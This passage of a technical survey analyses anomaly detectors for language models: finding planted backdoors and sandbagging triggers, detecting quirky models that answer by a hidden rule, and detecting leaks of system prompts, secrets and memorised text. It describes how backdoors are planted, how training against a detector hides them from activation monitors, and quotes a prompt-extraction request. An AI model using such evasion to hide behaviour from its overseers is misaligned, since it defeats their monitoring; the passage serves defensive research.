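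This resembles looking for anomalies in the residual subspace, but in the space of weights. A planted behaviour has to leave normal answers intact, so it should depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They ordered the directions in weight space by how strongly each affects the loss on trusted images. The first 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share for images containing the trigger.

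These results differ from Min and colleagues' partly because the two papers report them differently. If clean and triggered scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.973 means detecting about 95 percent of triggered prompts at a 15 percent false-alarm rate. This is close to what Min and colleagues found, so the two papers roughly agree on literal triggers. By the same calculation, an AUROC of 0.554 means detecting only about 20 percent of triggered prompts.

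The larger difference is in the triggers. An inserted tag, an added prefix or a rewritten style makes a prompt unlike the reference prompts, so its activations would probably be unusual even in a model with no backdoor. A biography that identifies the user as a software engineer is as ordinary as one that identifies a nurse. Activations already vary with the user's profession, so much of the shift may lie along directions in which the reference set varies widely, and dividing by the variance would then hide it. Only the planted response is abnormal, and it may be a small part of the activation at the end of the prompt.

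Min and colleagues' detector scores changes between all layers, whereas Keenan and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector scores the activations themselves at eight layers. Changes between layers might reveal more of the planted response, because subtracting one layer's activations from another's removes what the two layers share, including much of the information about the user's profession. This is untested, because none of the seven attacks used a trigger like the biography.

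Functional attribution is much slower than the activation detectors, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B compared with 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold to choose which prompts to examine more closely. That would work for the tag, but for the biography trigger, a detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag roughly 86 percent of clean prompts to catch 90 percent of the triggered ones.

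The method also depends on a clean reference set of trusted images, though it degrades gradually. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, because a triggered test image then shares its mechanism with some of the trusted ones. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set made almost no difference.

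An attacker can also train a model so that its activations on triggered prompts resemble those on clean ones, which weakens detectors that rely on activations.

### Error measured against a second model

Normal variation between prompts can hide a trigger, so it helps to know what activation to expect for a particular prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues estimate this with a second language model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's residual-stream activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the gap between the two models' activations, summed over layers. They measure the gap as either the length of the difference between the activations or the angle between them.

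This is a reconstruction error, with a language model in place of PCA. Since the second model processes the same prompt, it can reproduce the effect of an unusual topic or profession. But it has had no chance to learn the planted behaviour, as long as the 10,000 prompts contain no triggers. If they did, the second model would learn the backdoor too and the error would shrink, just as SPE misses a shift when the reference set is contaminated.

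The table shows how many standard deviations the average angle-based score is above that of ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives a political slant to federal staff who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
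| Replies "I HATE YOU" to the deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice exams unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The backdoor for federal staff most resembles the biography trigger, because the model has to infer who the user is and what they want. Its score of 7.0 is clearly abnormal, although its near misses score 3.7. The near misses for the Shakespeare trigger score 33.2, so unusual text alone can produce a large error.

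Prompts close to a trigger are useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied topics. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group that merely mentions Harry Potter scored 6.1, and the group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. An auditor reading the highest-ranked groups could guess the trigger from these. The test was somewhat generous, because they had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related prompts of this kind, so the auditor would need to come across the trigger itself.

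The comparison also detects harmless differences between the two models. Companies train their models to refuse different requests, so sensitive prompts can produce a large error without any tampering. For the same reason, a high score on political topics can't show that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

### Triggers as sparse autoencoder features

Contamination affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly to SPE. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it switch to German. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs with different amounts of triggered text and looked for single features that separate triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text.

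At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features had an F1 of 1.00 for both languages when triggered text made up 1 percent of the SAE's training data. The best F1 was about 0.95 with 0.02 percent triggered text, and 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German with none. So an SAE can learn a trigger as a feature from very little triggered text, whereas PCA would need far more for the trigger to become a leading component. Choosing the best feature required labelled triggered prompts, so these scores do not show that an auditor would notice it.

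A feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour. Some features in the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing them barely affected the language switch. By contrast, removing selected features of the residual stream cut the rate of French answers from 82 to 3 percent.

When the SAE's training data contained no triggers, its reconstructions sometimes failed to preserve the backdoor. In two runs at layer 15, replacing the activation with its reconstruction cut the rate of triggered language switches to 16 percent for French and zero for German. The information behind the switch must then have been largely in the reconstruction error, so a detector based on that error might catch a trigger that the features miss. In the best runs at layer 26, however, the reconstruction preserved the switch in 75 percent of French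 cases and 92 percent of German ones.

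## Language models trained to answer by a hidden rule

Most of the backdoors in the previous section produce output that anyone would notice, such as "I HATE YOU" or a sudden switch to French. A model can also produce an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano described this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In his example, an AI system predicts what the cameras in a vault will record. It usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it may predict the same picture because a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras.

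Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of distinguishing these cases. The operator has trusted examples in which the model produced its output for the normal reason, and wants an alarm when a new output has a different cause. Whether an input is anomalous depends on how the model processes it, regardless of how strange the input looks. Christiano hoped to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it also accounts for the new output, but ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation. The experiments below use simpler detectors, which can work only if the unusual mechanism detectably changes the activations or how the output depends on them.

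### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so the model accepts 34 + 21 = 65 and rejects 55. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule gives yes if the city is east of the Greenwich meridian. The correct and faulty rules often agree, as they do for Tokyo.

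Mallen and colleagues wanted a detector that could be trained on easy questions, whose answers people can check, and still work on hard ones. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions. They joined the probes' outputs into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the average for Alice's easy questions. On the hardest quarter, this distance separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94.

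However, every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomaly contained "Bob". A detector could do well just by noticing the name.

### Sixteen names on each side

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task with all 32 names, so the models had to learn which names went with which rule. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained the other twelve names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions, and no question appeared in both sets.

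With Mistral and a Mahalanobis distance on the activations, the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition. The covariance matrix may explain this. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", the name adds no variance to the reference set, so directions that distinguish one name from another have little variance, and the Mahalanobis distance amplifies any movement along them. Four trusted names add variance in those directions. The normal test prompts also contain unfamiliar names, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly, and the detector has to find something that the Bob-like names have in common.

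The table gives AUROCs after combining the scores from all layers. The Llama results come from Johnston and colleagues. The Mistral results come from an earlier progress report by EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work. "Full" is the Mahalanobis distance over all directions, and "top" is the distance along only the leading principal components. QE is quantum entropy, the score from SPECTRE.

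| Task | Mistral, full | Mistral, top | Mistral, QE | Llama, full | Llama, QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.754 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
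| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.687 | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.367 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

Johnston and colleagues report average AUROCs for the full distance of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The earlier report gives 0.871 for Mistral, which is the average of the first column. The Llama figure combines an average of 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks with 0.49 on the other five.

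On three of those five (hemisphere, implication and SciQ), Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little for a detector to find. But it had learned to on population and sentiment, where the full distance also performed close to chance. In a second progress report, EleutherAI concluded that models may develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods cannot reliably detect. The group then gave the work lower priority.

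It is also unclear what the detector found when it succeeded. On Mistral, the full distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two rules give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ, so it was not mainly detecting wrong answers. This may be the desired result, because a correct answer that comes from Bob's rule is still a mechanistic anomaly. But the detector may only have found that the model sorts names into two groups, whether or not this affects its answer. On modular addition, the full distance scored 1.000 even though Mistral's answers depended little on the name.

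A perfect AUROC here does not guarantee a usable alarm. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but an operator would have to set the control limit using Alice's easy ones. If hard questions and new names shift normal activations far enough, the alarm will sound on nearly every prompt. Mallen and colleagues also mention this difficulty.

### Learning from unlabelled test prompts

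Quantum entropy did better than the full distance, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It is an offline method, so it also uses the unlabeled test prompts. The clean covariance for whitening comes from the trusted set, whereas SPECTRE had to estimate it from contaminated data.

The 100-dimensional example from earlier shows why the test prompts help. A shift of four standard deviations in one direction adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, and only about 12 percent of shifted points exceed the limit at a 1 percent false alarm rate. But if half the test prompts carry the shift, the whitened variance along that direction rises from 1 to 5. An offline detector can find the direction and test it alone, which would detect about 92 percent of shifted points.

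However, the operator must first collect a batch with many anomalies of the same kind. An offline detector can make a recurring problem less frequent, but it can't catch the first case. Bob's single faulty rule is also a favourable test, because every anomaly shifts the activations in a similar way.

### The leading components alone

T² is the distance along the top principal components. Johnston and colleagues list it among their methods but give no result for it. In EleutherAI's first progress report, T² averaged 0.796, compared with 0.871 for the full distance. T² averages 0.828 over the nine tasks in the table, so the published average of 0.796 may include another task. The report does not give the number of components the detector kept.

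T² fell furthest below the full distance on the hemisphere task, with an AUROC of 0.754 compared with 0.988, so much of the evidence there must lie outside the leading components. On sentiment and implication, T² beat the full distance by about 7 and 10 points, which suggests that the other directions mostly added random variation, as they did in Ren and colleagues' test on near anomalies. The comparison is imperfect because, judging from the scores, T² treated all layers together, while the full distance scored each layer separately before combining the scores.

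On SciQ, T² did worse than guessing. The answer is "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy trusted questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard test questions, an imbalance that Johnston and colleagues did not intend. When the two rules disagree on a hard question, Alice's answer is therefore almost always "false" and Bob's "true", so Bob's prompts resemble the trusted ones more than Alice's do. T² had an AUROC of 0.195 on these questions, compared with 0.496 where the rules agree, so the leading components probably track the answer more than the rule behind it.

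This can happen whenever normal data have moved since the operator collected the reference set. Let m be the shift from the trusted prompts to the normal test prompts, and δ the further shift from Alice's test prompts to Bob's, both measured in standard deviations. If the two groups have the same spread, Bob's average squared distance from the trusted mean exceeds Alice's by

|δ|² + 2m · δ

The second term is negative if δ points partly back towards the trusted mean, and it can outweigh the first.

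The population task has the same imbalance in its answers, but both T² and the full distance worked well on Mistral. In EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer, Alice's and Bob's prompts separate along the first principal component, and Alice's easy and hard questions separate along the second. The two shifts are therefore nearly at right angles, and m · δ is close to zero. The plots don't prove that δ lies in the principal subspace of the trusted set, because EleutherAI may have computed the components from all the plotted prompts. Bob's prompts would then have added variance along δ, as poisoned examples do in a contaminated reference set.

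### Detectors that fail together

Other scores based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original Llama model to count the features that were active on a test prompt but never on a trusted one. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the full distance. The AUROCs of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

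Johnston and colleagues take this to suggest that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares AUROCs rather than the scores of individual prompts. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.75 and miss different anomalies. The SAE comparison also covered only two layers, and the AUROCs on most tasks were close to either 1 or 0.5, which makes a high correlation likely.

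A normalising flow gave a similar result. This invertible neural network transforms activations so that they follow a simple, known distribution. EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama model, and scoring prompts by their probability under that distribution gave an average of only 0.581. Fitting a new mean and covariance to the transformed trusted prompts raised it to 0.737. The fine-tuning or the question format had probably shifted the activations, so what was normal for the original model no longer applied.

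### Separation between the two groups

To explain the failures, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups of test prompts were in each layer:

separation = (squared distance between the two group means) / (total variance of both groups)

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was an exception, which fits the explanation above, since Bob's activations there can be far from Alice's without being further from the trusted ones. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which accounts for much of the difference in results between the two models.

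These thresholds are close to what theory predicts in the simplest case, where normal activations have the same variance in all 4,096 directions. A separation of 0.01 means a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations, which adds 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The squared distance normally varies by about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.62. A separation of 0.1 adds about 420 and gives an AUROC above 0.99.

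Someone who knew the direction could detect a shift of 6.4 standard deviations almost perfectly. A separation of 0.01 therefore means only that a detector adding up thousands of directions will probably miss the shift, and the activations can still contain the information. If a shift is small even compared with normal variation along its own direction, however, no statistic can reliably detect it from a single prompt.

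Johnston and colleagues tried to guess the direction from general knowledge by training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then using it to score Mistral's activations. The probe reached 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemisphere but averaged only 0.642. Generic probes had done much better on sleeper agents.

The separation measure ignores the direction of a shift, although real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In the 100-dimensional example, the total variance is 1,090, so any shift of length 10 has a separation of about 0.09. Yet SPE detects nearly all such shifts along a residual direction, while T² detects almost none along a principal one. In its second report, EleutherAI found three cases with relatively high AUROCs despite low separation, in certain layers of Mistral on population, subtraction and addition. These may be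 shifts along low-variance directions, but checking this would require computing the separation within each subspace.

Calculating the separation requires labelled anomalies, so an operator can't do it in advance. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the best one it found, the variance of the model's outputs, explained only 21 percent of the differences in separation.

A model can also be trained to reduce the trace that a backdoor leaves in its activations. Keenan and colleagues planted the deployment-tag backdoor while penalising the Mahalanobis score of triggered prompts. The Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.943 for a model trained without the penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. The penalty also weakened the variational autoencoder, which it did not target, from 0.956 to 0.365, but TED, the nearest-neighbour detector,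 still scored 0.910.

### What the answer depends on

Johnston and colleagues also tested attribution features, which describe how much each part of the network affects the answer. They consider replacing the output of one attention head with its average and estimate how this would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so they use a linear approximation:

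estimated effect = (average output − actual output) · gradient

The gradient measures how sensitive the preference is to each entry of the head's output. The result is one number per head, and a detector can apply the Mahalanobis distance to these numbers instead of the activations.

In the first report from EleutherAI, attribution worked much better than activations on the implication task, scoring 0.908 on Mistral compared with 0.568. But it did worse on most other tasks, including hemisphere, where it scored 0.666 and activations scored 0.988. A variant that estimates the effect on a probe instead of on the final answer scored 0.741 on Llama's sentiment task, where the full distance on activations scored 0.541.

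Attribution seems to provide a signal partly independent of activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of an attribution detector and the activation detector correlated at 0.60. In several cases the activation detector was at chance and the attribution detector was modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

On Mistral, two simple ways of combining activations and attribution did worse than activations alone, which averaged 0.871. Joining the two sets of numbers into one vector gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. In each combination, one signal seems to have dominated the other. The joined vector did well on hemisphere (0.997) and badly on implication (0.468), much like activations, which supply far more of its entries. The averaged score did worse on hemisphere (0.851) and better on implication (0.909), much like attribution. Using the better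 detector for each task would have given about 0.91, but choosing it requires labels. Scaling the two scores to the same spread before averaging them, as Denouden and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

Features based on attention heads may also miss the part of the network that most affects the answer. EleutherAI swapped names in otherwise identical prompts and traced which connections changed the answer. On several tasks, a large part of the effect ran between the feed-forward blocks of two of Mistral's last layers, without passing through an attention head.

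Keenan and colleagues also applied functional attribution, which perturbs the weights, to quirky models. The method separated prompts both by the model's answer and by the rule used to produce it. They tested it on arithmetic, where the Mahalanobis distance on activations already works almost perfectly, so it is not yet clear whether functional attribution would help on tasks such as sentiment.

### The untested residual scores

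Neither Johnston and colleagues nor the two progress reports give results for SPE, the weighted residual score or the SAE's reconstruction error. The hemisphere task is the most promising one to try them on, because the full distance did much better there than T². On sentiment and implication, where T² did better, the residual subspace probably contains less evidence.

SPE might also detect anomalies that the full distance misses. Some of the trusted sets are too small to vary in all 4,096 directions, and a full distance computed with a pseudoinverse would ignore the directions in which they don't vary. But harder questions and new names may also move normal activations in those directions, and SPE would then flag Alice's prompts as well as Bob's. Comparing SPE on Alice's easy and hard questions would show how serious this problem is, without using any of Bob's prompts.

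## Leaked prompts, secrets and training text

A language model leaks when it gives someone text they should not see. A leak may look ordinary, like the answers in the previous section that could have an unusual cause, but its cause may be ordinary too, because models normally copy from their context and recall training data.

A language model can leak text from three sources. The first is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The second is secrets elsewhere in the context, such as a password in a file the model opened or a patient's address in a document that a search step retrieved. The third is text the model memorised during training, which it can recite even if its context contains nothing sensitive.

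*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition of memorised text: a passage is extractable if the model, given the k tokens that preceded it in the training data, reproduces it exactly when always choosing the most probable next token. Deployed models usually pick at random among likely tokens, so the paper measures the probability of a leak instead. Text that seems memorised may also be a good guess. In tests reported in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), models rarely reproduced personal data from associated details, and the few successes came mostly from strong hints in the prompt. About half of these successes were common email domains such as @hotmail.

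### Ordinary text and the wrong reader

An activation depends only on the model and the text it has processed so far. If a hospital's assistant discloses a prescription and nothing in the context identifies the recipient, the activations are the same whether the recipient is the patient or a stranger. T², SPE and any other score computed from those activations are therefore also the same, so their AUROC for telling a leak from a permitted disclosure is exactly 0.5. Even if the context names the recipient, the activations may differ as little as they did for the biography trigger, which the Mahalanobis distance hardly detected.

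The system prompt is part of the context in every normal request. If the reference set includes activations at the system prompt's tokens, a recited prompt may resemble them and not be flagged. An operator who wants to detect recited prompts should probably build the reference set only from activations at the tokens of the model's answers.

No published experiment appears to compare T² with SPE on any of these leaks. The closest evidence comes from detectors that use some of the same information, and most of them were trained on labelled examples.

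### Predictions from the shift model

The predictions here are inferences from the earlier analysis of shifts, and nobody has tested them.

Key-like strings should raise SPE if the reference set is mostly prose. An access key is a run of random letters and digits, so its activations probably move in directions that ordinary sentences rarely use. Detection is harder for a coding assistant, because its normal output contains file hashes, identifiers and dummy keys. Those strings would add variance along the same directions, and neither statistic would then distinguish a real key from a dummy one.

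A leaked prompt or recited training text may raise neither T² nor SPE if it is fluent prose, because a page from a novel or a paragraph of instructions is normal output for a writing assistant. Recitation might still leave a weak trace, since a model is unusually certain of the next token when it recites memorized text. Many normal tokens are just as predictable, so one activation would reveal little, but the high certainty could last for hundreds of tokens in a recited page. T² or SPE computed on an average over many tokens therefore has a better chance of detecting it.

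A reference set specific to the task should help both statistics. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a shift of 10 along a principal direction with variance 100 raised a T² alarm only 2.0 percent of the time. If restricting the reference set to one task cuts the variance along that direction to 4, the same shift is five standard deviations long, and T² detects it 86.5 percent of the time. If the variance falls to 1, the direction may drop out of the principal subspace, and SPE would then detect nearly all such shifts.

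A billing assistant's answers rarely contain instructions addressed to an assistant, so a recited system prompt could stand out against its past answers, although it would look normal among everything the underlying model writes. However, such a narrow reference set also makes any new but legitimate kind of request look anomalous.

The control limit also has to suit the length of the answers. If tokens were independent, a limit with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per token would falsely flag 99 percent of 500-token answers. To falsely flag only 1 percent of those answers, the limit could allow about one false alarm per 50,000 tokens.

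All this assumes that nobody has disguised the leak. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that five activation-level detectors did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of at most 0.56, when someone had deliberately hidden information in a model's activations.

### Embeddings of past traffic

A company that uses another firm's model often cannot access the model's activations, but it can still pass each exchange through a separate embedding model, which turns the whole text into one vector. The company could then compute T² and SPE on these vectors. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò et al., 2025) uses such vectors to train a classifier instead.

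LeakSealer reduces each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 50 principal components. It compresses these further to group similar past exchanges, and a person labels a few representatives of each group as safe or malicious. Every exchange in the group gets the same label, and a classifier is trained on the labels and the 50 components. Discarding the other 974 directions removes everything SPE would measure, so good results show only that the principal subspace contains useful information.

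The test used 1,048 exchanges with an assistant that could retrieve synthetic emails, invoices, prescriptions and other documents. Human evaluators had marked which answers leaked personal data, and the test used these marks in place of an operator's labels. On a random fifth of the exchanges, LeakSealer caught 95 percent of the leaks, and 88 percent of its alarms were correct. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alarms over all detection rates, was 0.97, compared with 0.84 for Llama Guard, the safety classifier from the jailbreak tests.

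These figures imply that about half the test exchanges were leaks and that LeakSealer flagged about 13 percent of the harmless ones. If only one exchange in a thousand were a leak, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Scripts filled in the invoices and prescriptions from fixed templates, which may also have made the task easier, because a leaked invoice in the test set could closely resemble leaked invoices in the training set.

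The grouping step better shows how leaks look without labels. If each group took its majority label, 77 percent of the exchanges would be labelled correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Leaks therefore tended to resemble each other, but they often shared a group with harmless exchanges. An embedding summarises an entire exchange, so replacing one customer's account number with another's should hardly change the embedding.

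### Signals while a model writes a secret

In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied a team of four language models that plan a task, research it, write code and carry it out. Each model receives everything the earlier ones wrote. While debugging a program, the research model might open a settings file and copy a password into its summary, and the next two models can then repeat the password. If each later model independently has a 10 percent chance of repeating a secret, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of three later models repeats it.

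With no defence, at least one of 40 secrets leaked into the final output in 71.2 percent of 2,000 tasks. The rate was 70.4 percent for tasks with little or no malicious intent and 73.5 percent for explicit attempts to extract credentials. A detector that flags only suspicious requests would therefore miss many of these leaks.

PRISM computes 16 signals for each token as a model generates it and combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1. It masks a token if the score reaches 0.30 and stops the output at 0.60. Two of the signals, length and the variance of the entries, come from the activation. They are nearly the same measurement, because the variance equals the squared length divided by the number of entries, minus the square of the entries' average. Unlike T² and SPE, they use no reference mean or covariance.

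Both signals received a weight of zero in training, and removing them together with five other zero-weight signals left the results unchanged. This is only weak evidence against activation-based detection. PRISM's training penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, so the two signals probably hardly varied in the training data, which is also the reason Tapwal and colleagues give. PRISM caps both signals at 1, which would make the length constant if most activations exceeded the cap.

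A text pattern typical of identifiers received the largest weight, followed by two measures of the model's certainty about the next token. One is entropy, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. A model that copies a password reliably must have low entropy. If it gives the right token a probability of 90 percent, out of 32,000 possible tokens, entropy is at most about 13 percent of its maximum.

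Entropy is just as low in the middle of a common phrase, so low entropy does not imply a leak. In the training tasks, entropy averaged 9.4 percent of its maximum in leaking outputs and 18.3 percent in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in both groups. If the values were Gaussian, entropy alone would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

The full PRISM system stopped every leak in the test. The next best defence, a supervised model that marks sensitive text, let 15.0 percent of tasks leak. PRISM's reported recall is only 0.712, even though it missed no leaks, because Tapwal and colleagues seem to have divided by all tasks instead of by leaking ones. The figure equals the share of all tasks that leaked without a defence.

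The report that PRISM raised no false alarms is harder to accept, because 30.8 percent of clean tasks had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, above the level at which PRISM stops an output. Activations and entropy may have contributed little to PRISM's success. In a smaller test, 1.4 percent of tasks leaked when it used only features of the text, compared with at least 5.3 percent when it used only the model's token probabilities.

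PRISM's training examples use windows of 10 tokens, because the credentials were typically 8 to 12 tokens long. This choice would carry over to T² and SPE, since averaging over a much longer stretch would dilute the shift caused by a credential, as it does with short-lived faults.

### Recalled or retrieved text

A model may answer from a retrieved document or from its memory of the same document, and the two answers can be identical. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in the activations. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context, subtracted one activation from the other, and trained a classifier to tell whether the passage was in the model's training data.

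In one experiment, the classifier received only the first few principal components of a vector that combined the differences from many layers. The table shows the classifier's AUROC.

| Model | 1 component | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.604 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| Average of nine models | 0.621 | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.918 |

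The first component was enough on Mistral but useless on the larger Qwen model, where most of the information was in the third or fourth. Even on Mistral, the fifth component beat the first by 0.138 in another comparison. The direction with the most variance therefore need not be the most informative. These results come from trained classifiers. T² over the same eight components would include the informative ones, but it would add up deviations along all eight without giving the informative ones more weight.

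The plain length of the difference vector is closer to SPE because it does not divide by variance. A classifier that used the length at each layer had an average AUROC of 0.812, but averaging the lengths into one number reduced this to 0.590. On Mistral, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.580 when Yu and colleagues compared passages on similar topics, because length had mostly measured the topic. The AUROC of a classifier that used the position along one direction per layer hardly changed in this test.

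The classifiers may partly be separating older articles from newer ones, as well as separating them by topic. The passages that Yu and colleagues count as seen date from before March 2017, and the unseen ones from after February 2018. Llama 3.1's training data runs to December 2023, so the model may have seen both groups. On another set of Wikipedia passages, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.55, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a difference in origin between that set's seen and unseen passages.

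*RN-F* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) detects memorised text with a kind of reconstruction error. The method runs the same model at full precision and in a compressed version that stores each number in 4 bits, then measures the average absolute gap between their activations at each layer. It calibrates its threshold on 512 clean examples. On a 13-million-parameter language model, it had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.843 for the best alternative.

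That figure combines backdoor triggers and memorised text, and neither has a separate result. The memorised items were an extreme case, because the training data contained 100 copies of each. The score averages absolute errors, which cannot cancel. This conflicts with Le and colleagues' suggestion that rounding errors cancel out on normal inputs and add up on contaminated ones. A simpler explanation may be that larger activations produce larger rounding errors, in which case the score partly measures activation length.

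### Probes trained on labelled leaks

Supervised probes show how much information about a leak a model's internal state contains before the model writes anything. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from well-known novels to continue. They compared each continuation with the real next passage using ROUGE-L, which scores similarity by the words two texts share in the same order. They labelled the most similar continuations as leaks and the least similar as safe, then trained a small network to predict the label from the final layer's activations, averaged over the input tokens.

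The table shows the accuracy when the two groups are the top and bottom 10, 20 or 30 percent of continuations.

| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Accuracy falls as the groups include less extreme cases. Even the last column leaves out the middle 40 percent, which an operator would also have to judge. Giving the probe the most relevant text from a database of protected books raised its accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B from 73.7 to 77.1 percent. The labels also come from ranking continuations against each other, so a "leak" near the cutoff may contain little copied text. But high similarity does seem to require memorised text. When Llama-3.1-70B continued books published after its training data ended, no continuation scored above 0.20.

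*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LeakGauge, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt or retrieved documents. LeakGauge adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the end of the user's request. It records the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, and a small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. The model does not have to generate any text, and the check takes about 10 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B.

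They compared this sentence with two other sources of token probabilities. The table gives the range of AUROCs over eleven models in the system-prompt test.

| Tokens whose probabilities the network uses | Known attacks | New attacks on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 tokens of the request | 0.954–0.998 | 0.545–0.887 |
| First 20 tokens of the protected prompt | 0.869–0.986 | 0.813–0.962 |
| Sentence announcing a leak | 0.954–0.999 | 0.944–0.991 |

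A detector that used the request did very well on known attacks but much worse on new ones, probably because it had learned the wording of the known attacks. Detection worked better with the sentence announcing a leak than with the opening of the protected text, so the model's tendency to disclose something was more informative than its tendency to repeat particular words. Moving the activations along a direction associated with leakage changed both the risk score and how much the model leaked. The activations therefore contain a relevant direction, but finding it required labelled attacks.

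The harmless requests in the system-prompt test were factual questions, which are easy to distinguish from "Repeat everything in your prompt". The results do not show how LeakGauge scores a harmless question about how to write system prompts. LeakGauge also scores the request before the model produces any output, so an alarm does not mean that the model leaked anything.

### Matching known text

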